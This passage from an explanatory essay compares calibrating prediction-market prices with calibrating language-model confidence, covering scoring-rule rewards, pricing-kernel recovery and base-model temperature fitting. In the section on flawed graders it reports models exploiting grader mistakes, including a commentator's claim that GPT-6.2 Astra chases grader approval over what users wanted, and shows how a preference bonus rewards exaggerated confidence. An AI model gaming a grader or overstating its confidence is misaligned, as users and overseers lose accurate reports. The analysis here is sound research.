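The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. Platt scaling might have reduced the calibration error as much, but it couldn't have improved the ranking of answers. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.50, no better than chance, with the right-or-wrong reward to 0.69 with the Brier term. The gain in informativeness was modest. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model.

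Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from asking the model to write about its doubts. Adding this written analysis to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 even without it. The method helped less with Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 with the Brier term and 0.36 without it.

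### Rewarding only the stated confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score to train Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. The model first wrote an answer, then stated its confidence in that answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Training kept the answer fixed and rewarded only the stated confidence, which avoided the problem of deliberately wrong answers. The paper also tested the model on medical and common-sense questions.

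| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

Accuracy on the trivia questions stayed at 63.1%. On unfamiliar questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, but calibration improved only on the medical exams. A scoring rule makes honest confidence the best policy on the training questions, but the proof does not cover other questions. Damani and colleagues' model still had an average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Neither study tested forecasts of future events.

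A model can also look well calibrated on a new subject by accident. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on right-or-wrong rewards gave almost every answer a confidence of 85% to 100%. It seemed well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because its accuracy there happened to be about 90%.

### Flawed graders and mixed rewards

During training, an answer counts as right if the grader accepts it. If a grader accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, the confidence that scores best for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 68%. Polymarket prices have the same problem when a resolver makes mistakes.

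Bani-Harouni and colleagues accepted trivia answers that shared enough words with the correct one. Under this rule, "George W. Bush" would pass when the answer was "George H. W. Bush". Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers because a program can check these almost perfectly.

Open-ended tasks often need a language model as the grader, which gives the model in training more room to exploit the grader's mistakes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but we would expect such behavior from a model trained against a fallible grader.

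Developers also reward qualities other than accuracy, such as helpfulness and a pleasant style. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that the reward models used in preference training give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. Suppose such a preference adds 0.2x to a Brier reward, where x is the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is then highest at x = p + 0.1, so training would push the model to state 80% when the chance is 70%. The bonus rewards exaggeration, as the campaign donor's stake in the displayed price does.

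## Corrections that require knowing the cause of the error

Anyone who knows that a reward adds 0.2 times the stated confidence to a Brier score can correct the model's confidence by subtracting 10 percentage points, without checking any outcomes. Similarly, anyone who knows the pricing kernel can correct market prices for risk premia. However, the cause of an error is often harder to observe than the outcomes.

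### Undoing a pricing kernel and a reward

A pricing kernel multiplies real-world probabilities, and reward training multiplies those of the base model. To undo either, one divides by the same factor:

real-world probability ∝ risk-neutral probability / m

base model's probability ∝ trained model's probability × exp(−r/β)

Here m is the value of a dollar in each state, r the reward for each answer and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The parallel is an inference from the two formulas, not a finding from either field. On a yes-or-no question, both corrections subtract a constant from the logit:

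logit(p) = logit(q) − ln(m1/m0)

logit(base) = logit(trained) − (r_yes − r_no)/β

For the recession contract, the correction is the earlier log-odds shift of −0.41, which turns the price of 27 cents back into 20%. In the reward example with β = 0.2, the trained model gave answer A a probability of about 95%. The average rewards differed by 0.4, so the log-odds shift was 0.4/0.2 = 2, and subtracting it gives back the base model's 70%.

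Neither correction guarantees an accurate number, because they recover only traders' beliefs and the base model's probabilities, and both can be wrong.

A strong reward also makes the second correction sensitive to small errors. With β = 0.1, the shift is 4, and an error of 0.1 in the estimated reward difference changes it by 1. The correction could then give 46% or 86% when the base model's probability is 70%. Mistaking a kernel ratio of 1.5 for 1.2 has a smaller effect, giving 24% instead of 20%.

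### Estimating the kernel from options and returns

Nobody publishes the pricing kernel, so economists estimate it, usually from options on the S&P 500 share index. Shiraya, Yamakami and Yamazaki (2026), in *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices*, describe two approaches. ("Stochastic discount factor" is another name for the pricing kernel.)

The older approach compares the risk-neutral distribution, which option prices at many thresholds give much as Kalshi's threshold contracts do, with a real-world distribution estimated from past returns. If options imply a 3% chance that the index will fall by more than 10% next month, and such falls occurred in 2% of past months, the risk-neutral odds are about 1.5 times the estimated real-world odds.

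That ratio equals the kernel ratio only if investors expect the future to resemble the past. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, points out that a high option price for a crash can mean that investors demand a large premium, or that they consider a crash more likely than its historical frequency. History is also a rough guide to rare events, since forty years of monthly returns would contain only about ten falls of the kind in the example.

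The second approach is to find a kernel that prices options correctly on average. For each past date, one multiplies an option's eventual payoff by the kernel's value in the state that occurred. The average of these products over many dates should equal the option's average price. This avoids estimating either distribution separately, but it still relies on past payoffs.

In theory, the pricing kernel should fall steadily as the index rises, because an extra dollar is worth less to investors when they are richer. Many studies instead find kernels shaped like a U or a W. Shiraya and colleagues let the kernel's width vary with market volatility and find a hump at small falls in the index, with a clearer W shape for longer-dated options. Their kernel predicted stock returns better than existing benchmarks, so it contains some information about risk premia.

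Applying such a kernel to a binary contract also requires knowing how the index would react to the event. Suppose share prices would be 3% lower if candidate A won than if A lost, and traders have a relative risk aversion of 3. The kernel ratio is then 0.97⁻³, or about 1.10, and a price of 50 cents implies a 47.7% chance. With a risk aversion of 10, the same price implies 42.4%. Ross notes that published estimates of risk aversion range from two or three to 500.

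The kernel matters least for events that hardly affect most people's wealth, such as whether one company's earnings beat analysts' forecasts. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, derive conditions under which the prices of such contracts equal subjective probabilities. One day before the announcements, these markets forecast 78% of outcomes correctly, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

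### Ross's recovery theorem

Ross proposed a way to find both the kernel and the real-world probabilities from prices alone, without any historical returns. It requires prices for every possible move from one state of the economy to another. Suppose that years are either good or bad, and that people can buy claims to $1 in either kind of year:

| This year | Price of $1 if next year is good | Price of $1 if next year is bad | Price of a sure dollar | Risk-neutral chance of a bad year |
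|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 87.30 cents | 11.64 cents | 98.94 cents | 11.8% |
| Bad | 16.17 cents | 77.60 cents | 93.77 cents | 82.8% |

Ross assumes that the kernel for a move from state i to state j has the form δ × h(j)/h(i). The constant δ measures impatience, and h is the value of a dollar in each kind of year. Write k for h(bad)/h(good). Dividing each price by the kernel gives a real-world probability, and the probabilities in each row have to add up to 1:

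(0.8730 + 0.1164/k) / δ = 1

(0.1617k + 0.7760) / δ = 1

The only positive solution is k = 1.2 and δ = 0.97. The real-world chance of a bad year is therefore 0.1164 / (0.97 × 1.2) = 10% after a good year, and 80% after a bad one. With more states, solving the same equations means finding an eigenvector of the price table. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees exactly one positive solution as long as every state can eventually lead to every other.

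Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014) point out in *Misspecified Recovery* that without Ross's assumption there are more unknowns than prices. With n states, there are n² prices, but n² kernel values and n(n−1) probabilities are unknown. For two states, that is four prices and six unknowns. Ross's assumption reduces the unknowns in the kernel to two, k and δ, which leaves four unknowns in total, the same as the number of prices.

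The information about risk comes from interest rates. In the example, the price of a sure dollar implies a rate of 1.1% in good years and 6.6% in bad ones. If the rates were equal, k = 1 would solve the equations, and the recovered probabilities would be the risk-neutral ones. Ross proves that this holds for any finite number of states. Mu (2022) finds in *The Ross Recovery Theorem and The Term Structure of Interest Rates* that the recovered distribution stays close to the risk-neutral one in market data.

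### Why recovery can return the wrong probabilities

Borovička and colleagues argue that Ross's method generally recovers a different set of probabilities from the real ones. In their analysis the kernel has a third factor:

kernel = δ × h(j)/h(i) × (recovered probability / real-world probability)

Ross's assumption amounts to setting the last factor to 1. This rules out shocks that permanently change the value of money.

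Suppose there is a 20% chance of a recession every year, whatever happened the year before. Each recession leaves people permanently poorer, so a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much if a recession comes as if it doesn't. Claims on next year then cost the same after a recession as after a normal year, and the interest rate never changes. Ross's method therefore returns the risk-neutral probability of 27% instead of the real 20%. The missing factor, which is the risk-neutral probability divided by the real one, is about 1.36 for a recession and 0.91 for a normal year.

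Borovička and colleagues show that the third factor can appear without permanent changes in income. It can arise in an economy that always returns to normal if people also care about news about the distant future. They cite two earlier studies of asset prices that found the factor to be large. The recovered probabilities are still useful for studying the prices of very long-term claims, but they shouldn't be read as forecasts.

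Jackwerth and Menner (2017), in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem work Empirically?*, tested the recovered probabilities against S&P 500 returns, using the same transform that Diercks and colleagues applied to Kalshi's economic contracts. All three tests rejected the recovered distributions. They did not reject a simple kernel based on constant relative risk aversion, or even a distribution made from the previous five years of returns. In the version published in 2020, they add that the recovered distributions also did not predict returns or volatility.

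One problem is that most of the prices the theorem needs are for contracts nobody trades. If the index stands at 1,000 today, there are options on moves from 1,000 but none on moves from 900. Jackwerth and Menner had to infer the missing prices from options with different maturities, and the results were unstable. When they added constraints to keep the prices reasonable, the kernel became almost flat, which brought the recovered probabilities back towards the risk-neutral ones.

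Prediction markets are even less suitable, because a contract on one election has no recurring states and no table of prices for moves between them. For these contracts, the practical choice is to assume a plausible range for m1/m0 and report the range of probabilities it implies. For example, if the ratio is between 1 and 1.2, a price of 50 cents implies a probability of 45% to 50%.

### Calibrating a model with its base model

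Model developers are in a better position than economists because they have the base model and can read its probabilities. Outsiders can do the same when a developer publishes both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Outsiders rarely know the reward used in fine-tuning, but they don't need it if they can compare the two models.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits a temperature for a post-trained model without an answer key. The method gives the post-trained model and its base model the same multiple-choice questions and keeps only those on which both prefer the same answer. It then chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

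The restriction is necessary because the base model's confidence is an estimate of whether its own answer is right. Suppose the models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the post-trained model is right 60% of the time and the base model 30%. Using a perfectly calibrated base model's confidence on every question would make the post-trained model underconfident by an average of 6 percentage points, which is 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.30).

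Disagreements also distort the temperature. With two possible answers, if the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than 50%, the best temperature for that question is infinite, since no finite one can bring the choice below 50%. (Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but with three or more it can fail if the base model's favourite is the other model's close second choice.)

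The table shows expected calibration error, averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU. The last column gives the error after ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to questions with known answers.

| Post-trained model | No correction | Fitted to the base model | Fitted to known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
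| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The base model was thus about as useful as known answers, although each subject had only a small set of them to fit. A larger set would probably have favoured ordinary temperature scaling. The remaining measured errors overstate the miscalibration, because a typical subject has only about 250 test questions. With so few split among ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of several hundredths.

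The reference model doesn't have to be the base model from which the miscalibrated model was trained. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used three small open base models instead. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and the best-calibrated reference gave the best result. This also shows that the method fits a slope using another model's estimate of how hard the questions are, rather than reversing GPT-4o's training. Under the reward formula, reversing the training would require a different shift on each question.

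Luo and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B after successive stages of post-training, again on medical questions. The error was 0.149 after imitation training, 0.251 after preference training and 0.252 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. In this model, at least, preference training increased the error more than the final stage did. Fitting to the base model reduced all three errors to 0.060 or less.

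The method can't help where the base model is badly calibrated. It did work on TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions, when the models judged whether a proposed answer was correct. Qwen2.5-32B's error fell from 0.310 to 0.052. But Luo and colleagues didn't test forecasts of future events, and it is largely unknown how well base models are calibrated on those.

A market's closest equivalent to a base model would be forecasts from people who answer the same questions without betting money. One could estimate the kernel from the gap between their forecasts and the price. But the gap would also include any difference in knowledge, as when Kalshi's traders disagreed with professional forecasters about inflation. Unpaid forecasts also had the larger errors in Yang's data, so they would need correcting first.

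### Skilled traders on Polymarket

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can see which accounts tend to be right. In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied 1.72 million accounts and about $13.8 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. According to the Jerusalem Post, they found that roughly 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome (price discovery). These traders are often the first to react to news, and their trades predict both the next price changes and the final results.

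Large profits alone don't prove skill, because somebody who bets heavily on a few longshots may just be lucky. According to LeCompte in *Wisdom of a Few?*, the study therefore compares the directions of an account's trades with random ones. With so many accounts, some will pass any such test by luck, so the better evidence is that 44% of the accounts the test classed as skilled were still classed as skilled in later data. If the test had picked accounts at random, only about 3% should have qualified again.

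*Whether Is Not When* (2026) reports that the top 1% of profitable users take 76.5% of all profits. But some of this money comes from good trading rather than good forecasting. According to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, a 2026 study by Akey and colleagues found that traders who post offers have an advantage over those who accept them. A trader who repeatedly posts offers to buy at 49 cents and sell at 51 can make money without any opinion about the event.

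*Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) examined 971 active accounts it had identified as possible "smart money". These accounts made 3.4 million trades in about a week in October 2026, or roughly 3,500 each, so software must have made most of the trades. The accounts bought at prices across the whole range, so a reader can't recognise skilled buying from the price alone.

### Weighting traders by skill

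If traders have logarithmic utility, the price is an average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. Ideally, the weights would reflect skill instead, but trades don't reveal beliefs precisely. Someone who buys Yes at 60 cents may think the chance is 63% or 95%. Forecasting polls avoid this problem because participants state their probabilities. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2016) found markets and polls equally good at identifying elite forecasters, and recommends small, select crowds.

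On an exchange, a more realistic approach is to add the net purchases of skilled accounts to the recalibration formula:

logit(corrected) = a + b · logit(price) + c · (net skilled purchases)

The coefficient c measures only information that the price does not yet reflect. If skilled traders have already pushed a contract from 60 to 70 cents and the true probability is 70%, c should be zero, however well informed they were. Since these traders account for most price discovery, the correction is likely to be most useful in the short period between their first trades and the market's full reaction.

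Weighting traders by past skill also misses the people who may know most. *ForesightFlow* (2026) reports that six newly created accounts bought Yes at prices as low as 10 cents hours before the US–Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, and made about $1.2 million. This weighting would have ignored them because new accounts have no track record.

One can look for unusual trading instead of skilled accounts. On Kalshi, Bartlett and O'Hara found that one-sided buying or selling predicted losses for makers in contracts on people and companies, but not in broad ones. However, *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found larger forecasting errors in markets with more one-sided trading. Events in these markets may be harder to predict, so one-sided trading is a reason to be cautious about a price, but it doesn't show how far to adjust it.

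### Skilled accounts and a model's internal signal

Looking inside a language model serves the same purpose, but there is more to gain than with a market price, which already includes much of what skilled traders know because they profit by trading on it. In the Gemma model Cacioli studied, a probe of the activations separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated confidence, which left out most of that information.

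Researchers need past outcomes for both methods, to identify the skilled accounts on an exchange and to fit the probe to a model's activations. Once fitted, the probe gives an estimate for each new question, while skilled traders may not trade in a particular market. Traders can also respond to being watched, whereas reading a model's activations doesn't change them. If others start copying an account, its owner can open a new one, and the copied trades move the price until the signal is worthless.

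Lack of access is the main obstacle to making these corrections for models. Only the developer of a closed model can read its activations, whereas anyone can inspect accounts on Polymarket. The advantage of using activations could also be smaller in frontier models that already state informative confidence levels.

### Corrections with no counterpart

Some causes of error exist only in markets or only in models. A single model answer involves no locked capital to discount and no trading fee. If a model outputs 96% for an event a year away, dividing by D = 0.96 would wrongly turn that into certainty. The no-trade bands around prices don't apply either, because changing a model's answer from 50% to 51% incurs no fee.

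Adding the token probabilities of "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" makes sense because the two wordings share the probability of one answer. Two market contracts on the same election with different titles don't split a probability this way, because each pays a full dollar. If one costs 60 cents and the other 58, adding them gives a meaningless 118%. Adding prices is correct only for mutually exclusive outcomes, for instance to get a party's chances from the prices of its candidates.
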